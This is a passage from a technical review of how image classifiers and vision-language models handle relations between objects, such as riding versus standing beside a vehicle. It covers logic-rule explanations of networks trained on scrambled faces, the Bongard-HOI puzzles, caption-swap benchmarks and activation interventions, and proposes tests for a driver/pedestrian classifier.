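| Flux.1 Kontext | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| InteractEdit | 0.51 | – |
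| Nano Banana (Google) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| OneHOI | 0.60 | – |
| Wan 2.2, video | – | 0.69 |
| Wan 2.2, video with rewritten instructions | – | 0.84 |

The two editors in both columns score about 0.2 higher in the second, so the benchmarks differ in their pictures, their judges or both. OneHOI's lead in the first column may be overstated, because the same detector selected its training pictures and scored its results. OneHOI may have learned to produce what this detector labels as riding. A detector can be wrong about riding in the same ways as a scene graph generator.

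On the second benchmark, the video method with rewritten instructions scored 0.93 for preserving the person and 0.86 for preserving the object. Nano Banana scored 0.95 and 0.86, so the video method depicted relations better while preserving appearance almost as well. But neither benchmark scores the background, and Gao and colleagues show that still-image editors sometimes add things nobody asked for, such as a scarf. An unrequested helmet would be a serious problem in the riding test.

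Video could also provide a good control. The clip starts from the original photograph, so an early frame shows the person still standing beside the motorbike, but redrawn by the same model that draws the later frames. Comparing this frame with one from just after the person gets on would remove much of the effect of the redrawing. The later frame should come before the motorbike moves off, because the background changes once it does.

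With any of these editors, the experimenter can protect most of the background by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside a box around the person and the vehicle, using the same box for the riding picture and the control. Ten attempts at each of the 69 photographs would give 690 riding pictures, of which about 410 would show the intended relation at OneHOI's 60% success rate. Someone would then have to check the pictures for added helmets, changed faces and leftover smears, which would take about a day. Some photographs may produce no usable picture, and the published scores don't show how well the editors do on bicycles and motorbikes specifically.

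Taking both photographs with a camera on a tripod would avoid most of these problems. A volunteer could stand beside a bicycle, then sit on it with both feet on the pedals while someone out of view steadies it. The helmet, street and light would be the same in both photographs. This would take more effort per pair and wouldn't explain the labels of the existing 259 photographs, but it would show whether a network responds to the change when no pixels have been painted.

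## A face classifier explained by the arrangement of its parts

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) trained networks on two classes that differ only in how the same parts are arranged, and then explained the networks. The class also depends on a relation in the driver and pedestrian experiment, but people assigned those labels, while the explanations of the bedroom classifier, a trained network, used only objects.

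The Picasso dataset consists of pictures of human faces. Each was made from a frontal photograph by covering the eyes, nose and mouth with skin texture and pasting in features cut from other photographs. Correct faces have every feature in its usual place, while a scrambled face may have an eye where the mouth should be. Every picture has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, so a list of parts is the same for both classes. The correct faces also have pasted features, so traces of the pasting don't distinguish the classes.

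They used three standard image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, which had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. They trained them further on 18,002 faces, half of them correct. On 1,998 test faces, all three networks were more than 99% accurate.

In *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, a dissertation on this line of work, Rabold (2024) writes that the features always go into the four original positions. If the two eyes count as the same, there are 12 ways to fill the positions, and only one is correct. A network that checked only whether the nose is in the middle would also accept 2 of the 11 scrambled arrangements. If the 11 are equally common, its accuracy would be about 91%. A network that checked only the eyes would reach about 95%. The three networks' accuracy therefore shows that they respond to more than one kind of part.

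### Learning a rule from examples

The explanations come from inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that turns examples and known facts into logical rules. Suppose a program has a list of who is male and who is whose parent in one family. Its examples include Ian, who is Kate's grandfather, and Jodie, a woman, who is not Mat's grandfather. It can then learn the rule

$$\text{grandfather}(A,B)\leftarrow \text{male}(A),\ \text{parent}(A,C),\ \text{parent}(C,B)$$

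which means that A is B's grandfather if A is male and is a parent of some C who is a parent of B. The letter C makes sure that both conditions are about the same person. The rolled-up roles from 2023 couldn't do this, which is why they confused the motorbike in the shop with the one on the road.

These experiments use Aleph, a program that picks one positive example and collects everything known about it into a very long rule. Then it searches for a shorter version that covers many positive examples and avoids the negative ones. It sets the covered examples aside and starts again with the rest.

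### From activations to a rule about faces

Aleph needs facts such as "the nose is above the mouth", but a picture consists of pixels. Rabold and colleagues produce the facts in three steps:

1. At each position in the picture, a layer of the network computes a list of numbers v, its activations. For each kind of part c, they train a detector that consists of a direction v_c and a threshold t_c, and that reports the part wherever ⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c. The training used 452 faces with masks marking the parts.
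2. They take the largest connected region that the detector reports, or the two largest for the eyes, and use its middle as the part's position.
3. They compare the positions. One part is above another if it is higher up and the horizontal distance is at most twice the vertical one. "Left of" works the same way, turned by 90 degrees.

Aleph then receives these facts for 100 faces, each labelled with the network's output. From each predicted class, Rabold and colleagues chose the 50 faces the network was least certain about.

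All the learned rules require a nose and a mouth. The table shows what else they require, and how often rule and network agreed on the 1,998 test faces:

| Network | Further conditions for a correct face | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | nose above mouth, some part above nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | nose above mouth, some part above nose | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | some part left of nose, above nose and above mouth | 99.05% | 19 |

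The rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 doesn't refer to eyes, but only one of the 12 arrangements satisfies it. The nose can't be in an eye's position, because nothing would be above it, or at the bottom, because the mouth couldn't be below it.

AlexNet's rule doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. If the nose and mouth swap places, the eye on the left is still above both. The rule rejects the resulting face only if that eye is too steeply above the nose to count as left of it, which is borderline with ordinary facial proportions. This may be why AlexNet's rule has the most disagreements.

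### What the agreement measures

The agreement, often called fidelity, is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E} I\big(f(e)=g(e)\big)$$

where E is the set of test pictures, f(e) is the network's output, g(e) is the rule's output, and I is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. If the network is right for a share a of the pictures and the rule for a share r, the agreement is at least a + r − 1. A perfect definition of a correct face, written before anyone had trained a network, would therefore agree with each of these networks more than 99% of the time.

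High agreement is thus almost guaranteed when the network is accurate and the rule matches the definition. As with retrieved counterfactuals, two networks that give the same labels for different reasons would get the same score. Only the pictures that a network misclassifies could reveal something about it, and each network misclassified at most 19. A better score would be the share of those mistakes that the rule reproduces.

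A network with a known fault would make a harder test. If every scrambled face in its training data had the nose out of place, the network could succeed by checking the nose alone. The right explanation would then be "some part above the nose and some part below it", which would imply that the network accepts a face in which only the mouth and an eye have swapped places.

### Where "above" comes from

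For the drivers and pedestrians, a separate scene graph generator supplied both the objects and the roles. Here the parts come from the activations of the network being explained. This ties the explanation more closely to the network, but less than it might seem, because the detectors worked best in early layers. AlexNet's nose detector used the second of five convolutional layers (the layers that scan the picture for patterns), while the training on faces changed only the last two convolutional layers and the layers after them. The same detector would have worked before the network was trained on scrambled faces. It shows that noses can be found in the activations, but not that the network uses them to classify faces. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen parts may not match the features that matter for the network's decisions.

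The relations come from a short program that compares the coordinates of two points, not from the network. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the network's activations encode "above". Rabold and colleagues chose spatial relations partly because the later layers of such networks can encode them, but that is not evidence that this network uses them.

A network could check for a nose near the centre of the picture and a mouth near the bottom without comparing their positions. It would still classify all 12 arrangements correctly, and Aleph would learn the same rule, including "above". Shifting whole pictures by various distances could reveal this, because the relations would stay the same. If the network then labelled correct faces "scrambled", it would be relying on fixed positions.

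### Swapping parts and asking the network again

An earlier method from the same group does alter the image. It builds on LIME, which hides patches of an image, records how the classifier's output changes, and gives each patch a weight. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid first combined LIME's approach with Aleph in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (2018), using drawings of ancient graves. In one version, a grave was labelled Iron Age if three neighbouring stones increased in size. Aleph recovered one of the labelling rules exactly, but the labels came directly from those rules, so there was no trained classifier to explain.

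In *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on pictures of coloured blocks in an 8 × 8 grid, where the class was "a green block is left of a blue block". Its accuracy on validation pictures was 93.47%. To explain one picture, the method takes the three grid cells with the largest LIME weights, swaps two at a time, and gives each new picture to the network. Aleph then learns a rule from the network's classifications. For the two pictures from this class, it found the intended rule.

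Swapping the green and blue blocks keeps both in the picture and leaves no traces of repainting, so it gives much better evidence about the network than a rule fitted to existing pictures. The evidence is limited, however, because three cells allow only three swaps, so the seven examples behind one of these rules can include at most four different pictures, counting the original.

This made the results for towers worse. A tower has a blue block at the bottom, with a green and a cyan block on top in either order. Aleph's rule was only that the cyan block is directly on top of something, and it fitted 81.82% of the 11 examples. Swapping the upper two blocks leaves a tower, while the other two swaps move the blue block off the bottom. One of those two swaps still leaves the cyan block on top of another block, so the rule wrongly accepts the result. With a fourth cell, the rule became "cyan above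 blue", which is still too general.

The method also needs parts that can trade places without leaving holes. Squares in a grid can, but a person and a motorbike can't.

### Near misses

A rule can also help choose a good counterexample. In 1970, the AI researcher Patrick Winston proposed teaching concepts with *near misses*, examples that fall just outside a concept. Two pillars that touch under a roof are a near miss for an arch, because an arch needs a gap. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses near misses to explain rules that a program has already learned.

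The GenME algorithm changes a condition in the rule and searches for an existing case that fits the changed version but not the original. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, it replaces "male" with "female" and finds Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Jodie is the nearest miss because only one person in the rule has changed. Users decide in advance which conditions the algorithm may exchange, such as "male" for "female" or "parent" for "child".

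Like a retrieved counterfactual, a near miss is an existing example, but its explanation can change only conditions that appear in the rule. If a rule for drivers required riding but had no condition about helmets, the explanation could replace "riding" with "beside", but it couldn't add or remove a helmet. The lists of edits in the driver experiment were not restricted in this way.

In an online study, 73 people rated how helpful different explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. For understanding what the concept "grandfather" excludes, near misses scored 4.30 and the rule 2.95. For understanding the concept in general, the rule scored 4.97 and near misses 2.93. The study collected opinions about helpfulness and did not measure understanding. Its rules described families and block structures, not a trained image network. If near misses were used to explain a network, they would be only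 as good as the rule they were based on.

### Photographs, and the missing "riding"

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to photographs of faces, teapots, vases and birds, and to images of tissue. Its method, CoReX, finds the filters (pattern detectors) in the network's last convolutional layer that contribute most to the output, locates the regions they respond to, and computes spatial relations between those regions. It doesn't need masks for chosen parts, and people can name the regions afterwards.

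They also switched off the filters that appear in the rules and measured the network's F1 score again. Both F1 columns are for networks whose irrelevant filters were already off:

| Pictures | Agreement of rules and network | Filters in the rules | F1 with these filters on | F1 with them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
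| Women and men, test (rules for women) | 99.75% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training (rules for teapots) | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, test | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

With the 31 filters in the rules switched off, the score on the Picasso test faces fell to about what a network would get by calling every face correct (0.667). This is direct evidence, which an agreement score cannot provide, that the network needs at least some of these filters. Switching off 31 other relevant filters would show whether the ones in the rules matter more than the others. For teapots and tissue, switching off the filters in the rules made no difference, even though the agreement was just as high.

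Switching off a filter removes a part altogether, so even the large drop doesn't show that the network compares positions. Finzel and colleagues can also forbid particular relations, but this changes only the rules, not the network.

A rule can include a relation that doesn't help separate the classes. Many of the photographs classified as women fit the rule "eyes above a smiling mouth", but eyes are above the mouth in every upright face, so only the smile can separate the classes. To test whether a relation matters, one can delete it from the rule and measure the agreement again. For the Picasso faces, the agreement would drop to about 50%, because every face has the same parts.

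CoReX's relations cover direction, distance, and whether regions touch or overlap, but not riding. Someone could define riding as a person being above a motorbike and touching it, but the customer trying out a motorbike in a shop would also fit that definition. Rabold and colleagues suggest learning relations from examples when nobody can define them in advance. A detector for riding, trained on a network's activations like the one for noses, could show whether those activations distinguish a rider from someone standing beside the motorbike. It would not show whether the network's label depends on that difference.

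## Tests in which only the relation between objects changes

The networks trained on Picasso faces had to respond to how the parts were arranged, because every face had the same parts. Most photographs don't require this, since a network can often infer the label from the background or from objects such as a helmet. To test whether image models respond to relations at all, researchers keep the objects fixed and vary the relation. They can do this by editing a photograph, but it is easier to collect photographs of different people doing different things with the same kind of object.

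### A puzzle about riding a bicycle

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Bongard-HOI*, built a test from such photographs. They borrowed the format from the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, whose puzzles show two groups of pictures and ask for the rule that separates them. (HOI stands for human-object interaction.) One of the puzzles works like this:

1. Six photographs show a person riding a bicycle.
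2. Six more show a person and a bicycle, but the person is doing something else with it.
3. A thirteenth photograph also shows a person and a bicycle, and the solver has to decide which group it belongs to.

The solver has to infer that the rule is about riding. Listing the objects doesn't help, because the list is "person, bicycle" for all thirteen photographs. Jiang and colleagues also cropped each photograph to a single interaction, which removes some of the background.

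The photographs came from HAKE, a collection with labels for 117 actions and 80 kinds of object. Many of the labels overlapped. Someone eating a carrot is usually holding it too, so a photograph of this can't serve as a counterexample to "hold carrot". Jiang and colleagues merged such labels, along with those for actions that look alike, such as petting and scratching a cat.

In 2022, people scored 91.42% on the test puzzles, where guessing would give 50%. This score leaves out the puzzles that none of three testers had solved, about 2.5% of the total. Counting those as failures would lower it to about 89%. The best method for learning from a few examples scored 55.82%. HOITrans, a detector of interactions, scored only 62.46%, although it had been trained on every interaction in the test.

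The way HOITrans solved the puzzles resembles a small global explanation. If D⁺ contains the triples it detects in the six positive photographs and D⁻ those in the six negative ones, the rule it settles on is

$$c=\text{majority vote}\,(D^{+}\setminus D^{-})$$

The rule discards every triple that appears in any negative photograph and keeps the most frequent of the rest, so one false detection can eliminate the correct triple. If the detector wrongly reports riding in 10% of the negative photographs, the chance that it does so in at least one of six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and riding is then discarded. Part of the low score may therefore come from this rule and not from the detector.

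### Scores since 2022

Vision-language models have since done much better. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Their reported test statistics imply that GPT-4o was about 75% accurate, even though it saw nine example photographs instead of twelve. To check whether GPT-4V had memorized the answers, they swapped the labels of the two groups, and its accuracy stayed the same.

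In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) compared eight open-weight models. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) had models list the objects and actions in each photograph, then searched for the logical rule that best separated the two groups.

| Solver | Accuracy on Bongard-HOI |
|---|---|
| HOITrans (2022) | 62.5% |
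| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | about 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.2% |
| InternVL3-8B with rule search (60.5% without) | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on 4,000 of the puzzles | 84.2% |
| People | 91.4% |

The studies used different samples of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may well score higher.

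It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from recognizing the relation. Vompa and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which they averaged the numbers that a model's image encoder computes for the photographs in each group, then assigned the thirteenth photograph to the group with the more similar average. This scored 72% to 74% with the encoders of five of the models, not far below the best untrained model. The numbers may reflect riding, but they may also reflect that riders are on roads and that people repairing bicycles crouch. Jiang and colleagues kept the kind of object fixed, but not the posture or the place. Running the same method on photographs with the person and bicycle masked out would show how much the surroundings contribute.

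Some of the errors have nothing to do with relations. Gemma 3 27B fell from 76.2% to 52.2% when the thirteenth photograph came first in the prompt instead of last. The photographs were the same, so the model can't have become worse at recognizing who was riding. Phi-3.5, a small model, never got above 60% on the puzzles, but scored 78.9% when Vompa and colleagues turned them into questions about one photograph with four possible answers, where guessing would give 25%. This means that the model recognizes many interactions and fails at comparing thirteen pictures, but only if the wrong answers named other actions with the same object. If they named other objects, the model could have chosen the right answer just by recognizing the object.

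The rule search of Wüst and colleagues shows that a rule can fit the examples without naming the right relation. For puzzles about carrying a surfboard, the search with 20 examples returned only "someone is holding", which fitted 96% of them. With 100 examples, the rule included holding, walking and a surfboard.

Specialized detectors, which have to name the interaction and draw boxes around the person and object, still make many errors. *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) lists scores of 46 to 48 out of 100 for two strong recent detectors on a benchmark with 600 interactions. Unlike the recall scores for scene graph generators, this score falls when a detector reports interactions that aren't there.

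### Swapping the words instead of the picture

Another kind of test keeps the picture the same and changes the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) had models choose between two captions for photographs from Visual Genome, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Both captions contain the same words, so a model that treats a caption as an unordered list can't tell them apart.

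Most of the models tested did little better than chance. CLIP, a widely used network that scores how well a caption fits an image, was right 61% of the time for verbs and 56% for spatial relations. BLIP, the captioning model that later described the driver photographs, scored 56% for verbs and 66% for spatial relations. Flava was right for only 25% of the relations. A model that ignored word order would score about 50%, so Flava did respond to word order but usually picked the wrong one.

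Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. CLIP learns by matching each image to its own caption among many others. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to identify it, and the model gains nothing by learning that the horse is eating the grass. To test this, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search benchmarks. Most models lost little accuracy, so here too models can match everyday photographs to captions without using relations.

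### When the wrong caption is absurd

People can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, on tests of this kind. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports the same weakness in the test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

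A model can succeed on these tests by preferring the more sensible caption, which makes good scores hard to interpret. When a later model scores 90%, it may be because it is better at judging which sentences are plausible. CLIP's poor scores still count against it, since it did badly even with this shortcut available. Hsieh and colleagues found that a popular remedy, training on captions with swapped words, was far less effective than the old tests had suggested.

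Hsieh and colleagues' replacement has 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that sound natural, and people removed any that happened to be true of the picture. The team then selected examples so that the wrong caption is the more plausible one half the time. In 1,406 examples, the wrong caption changes the relation, such as a man "standing" instead of "sitting" in front of a laptop. This kind of change separates a driver from a pedestrian. Reversing the roles would be useless for this purpose because the caption would describe something impossible, a motorbike riding a person.

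Reversal works better when both parties are people. *ROLECUE* (2026) consists of 192 generated images in which a person in a red shirt performs one of 12 actions, such as pushing, carrying or feeding, on a person in a blue shirt, or the other way round. "Red pushes blue" is as plausible as "blue pushes red", and the active person may stand on either side, so neither plausibility nor position reveals the answer. The test also includes the sentences without images, to detect any preference that comes from the text.

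### How strict the scoring is

Winoground, a test from 2022, avoids part of the plausibility problem by using two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Each caption fits one picture. Under the usual rule, a model passes only if it scores both correct pairings higher than both incorrect ones. A model that scores at random passes 16.7% of the time.

With captions adapted to the two street photographs, the scores of an imaginary model might be:

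| | "A person riding a motorbike" | "A person beside a motorbike" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the driver | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Photograph of the pedestrian | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The model prefers the right caption for each photograph, but it fails the test, which also requires each caption to score higher with its own photograph. "Beside a motorbike" scores 0.30 with the driver and only 0.26 with the pedestrian, perhaps because the driver's motorbike is larger and raises the scores of both captions. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that this rule underestimates models. They compare only the total scores of the two possible pairings, and here the correct pairing has the higher total, 0.31 + 0.26 = 0.57 against 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54.

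Scores depend heavily on the choice of rule. SigLIP-B16, a network similar to CLIP, scores 10.25% under the strict rule and 67% under the pairing rule, but the 67% is modest because guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 scores 69.75% under the strict rule and 91.38% under the pairing rule. Zhu and colleagues compare the 91.38% with a human score of 85.5% and conclude that GPT-4.1 surpasses people. That comparison favours the model, because the human score comes from the strict rule, under which people couldn't use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one picture.

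Models that compare an image with a caption through a single similarity score still do poorly under the strict rule. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 10.75% for SigLIP 2, which is below chance. Models that generate text do much better. In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026), a system that turns the captions into scene graphs and uses them to filter answers reached 66%, the best result for openly available models at the time. But the 400 Winoground examples also test world knowledge and unusual phrasing, so a model can fail for reasons other than the relation.

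*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tests simple spatial relations by swapping the positions of two objects and counting how often a model answers correctly both before and after the swap. Five models made no errors on synthetic scenes. On real photographs, LLaVA-1.6, an older model, was right 88.85% of the time on the original questions and 78.31% of the time on both versions. A model with an 88.85% chance of getting each version right would get both right about 79% of the time if its errors were independent, so this result looks more like ordinary errors than a failure to use position.

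The failures of 2022 are therefore not a good guide to current vision-language models. They are still relevant to classifiers built on CLIP-like encoders. Training a conventional network only on labels does no more than CLIP's training to make it learn a relation when the objects or background are enough to predict the label.

### Changing a relation inside the network

All these tests compare outputs, but *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) looked for a relation inside vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and updates each list layer by layer with information from other patches.

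The relation was "same or different". In the easier task, each picture contained two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network decided whether they matched in both. In the harder task, there were two pairs of objects, and the network decided whether the pairs showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both were mismatched. Networks first trained on large image collections with the CLIP or DINOv2 method were at least 97% accurate on both tasks.

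In the early layers of the CLIP network, an object's patches took in information mostly from each other. Around layers 5 and 6, they took in much more from the other object in the comparison. This suggests that the network first identifies each object and then compares the two.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by changing the network's activations. For two objects that differed only in colour, they replaced the part of one object's activations that encodes colour with the same part from a run on another picture, so that the colours matched. The network then classified the objects as "same", although the pixels hadn't changed. This worked only in the early layers, before the network compares the objects.

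For the harder task, the researchers trained a simple detector to tell from the network's activations whether a pair matched. They then added the detector's direction for "different" to the activations of a matching pair. When they did this at layer 5, the network reliably answered as if the pair didn't match. As a control, they added the direction for "same" to matching pairs, which had little effect.

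In the layers after that, the detector still identified the relation almost perfectly, but adding the direction no longer reliably changed the answer. This is direct evidence that a relation can be detectable in layers where changing it doesn't reliably change the output. The network may already have passed the result on to other patches by then.

The comparison was only partly abstract. It still worked when Lepori and colleagues replaced the colours with mixtures of familiar ones, but not when they replaced them with random numbers. Not all vision transformers learn the comparison. A network without earlier training scored 50.1% on the harder task, which is chance level. With extra training goals that pushed it to separate shape from colour and to compare objects in stages, it reached 94.1%, but only 77.4% on unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

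### From "same" to "riding"

Riding is harder to find than sameness. Unlike sameness, riding has a direction, since the person rides the motorbike and not the reverse. It also depends on posture, contact and position, whereas a network can judge sameness by comparing two lists of features. Lepori and colleagues also placed each object within its own patches, but a rider's leg and the side of the motorbike share patches, so there may be no separate set of numbers for each object.

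Researchers could still try the same intervention on a network that classifies drivers. They would train a detector to distinguish riding from standing beside the vehicle, add its direction for "riding" to the network's activations for a photograph of a pedestrian, and see whether the score for "driver" rises. As a control, they would add a direction of the same length for something irrelevant, such as the colour of the person's jacket. The detector's training pictures would have to show the same people and streets in both conditions, so that the direction represents riding and not a difference in the background, such as asphalt.

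### Using both kinds of evidence on the drivers

A behavioural test measures whether a relation affects the output, but the tester must first choose which relation to vary. Counterfactual explanations from scene graphs can supply candidates, because they show which relations differ between two classes. For the drivers and pedestrians, the main candidates are riding, wearing a helmet and a visible seat.

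A first check of a network that labels people as drivers or pedestrians could use Bongard-HOI's photographs of people who are with a bicycle but not riding it, shown one at a time. If the network labels most of these people "driver", it is probably responding to the bicycle. If it doesn't, the reason could still be posture or background, so the next step needs pictures that differ in only one respect.

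The staged photographs suggested earlier meet this need, and the volunteer can also pose with and without a helmet. With a motorbike, a network might give the four pictures these invented scores for "driver":

| | No helmet | Wearing a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Standing beside the motorbike | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Sitting on it as if riding | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Riding raises the score by 0.55 without a helmet and by 0.60 with one, so this network responds to riding or to the posture that goes with it. The helmet raises the score by 0.30 to 0.35. If a score above 0.5 means "driver", the helmet changes none of these four labels, but it could change the label of a rider who is harder to see. The scene graph explanation could identify the helmet only as a candidate, but the four pictures show that this network uses it.

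Testing the seat takes only one more picture, in which a cloth covers it while the volunteer stands beside the motorbike. If the score rises, the network treats a hidden seat as a sign of riding. Few people would have thought to test for this fault if the edits hadn't listed "have seat".

The list of candidates can also be incomplete. If the network separates the 259 photographs well but none of the candidates changes the score much, the network must be using something the scene graphs leave out, such as the way riders lean forward or the blur behind them. The researchers would then have to add those details to the descriptions and run the search again.
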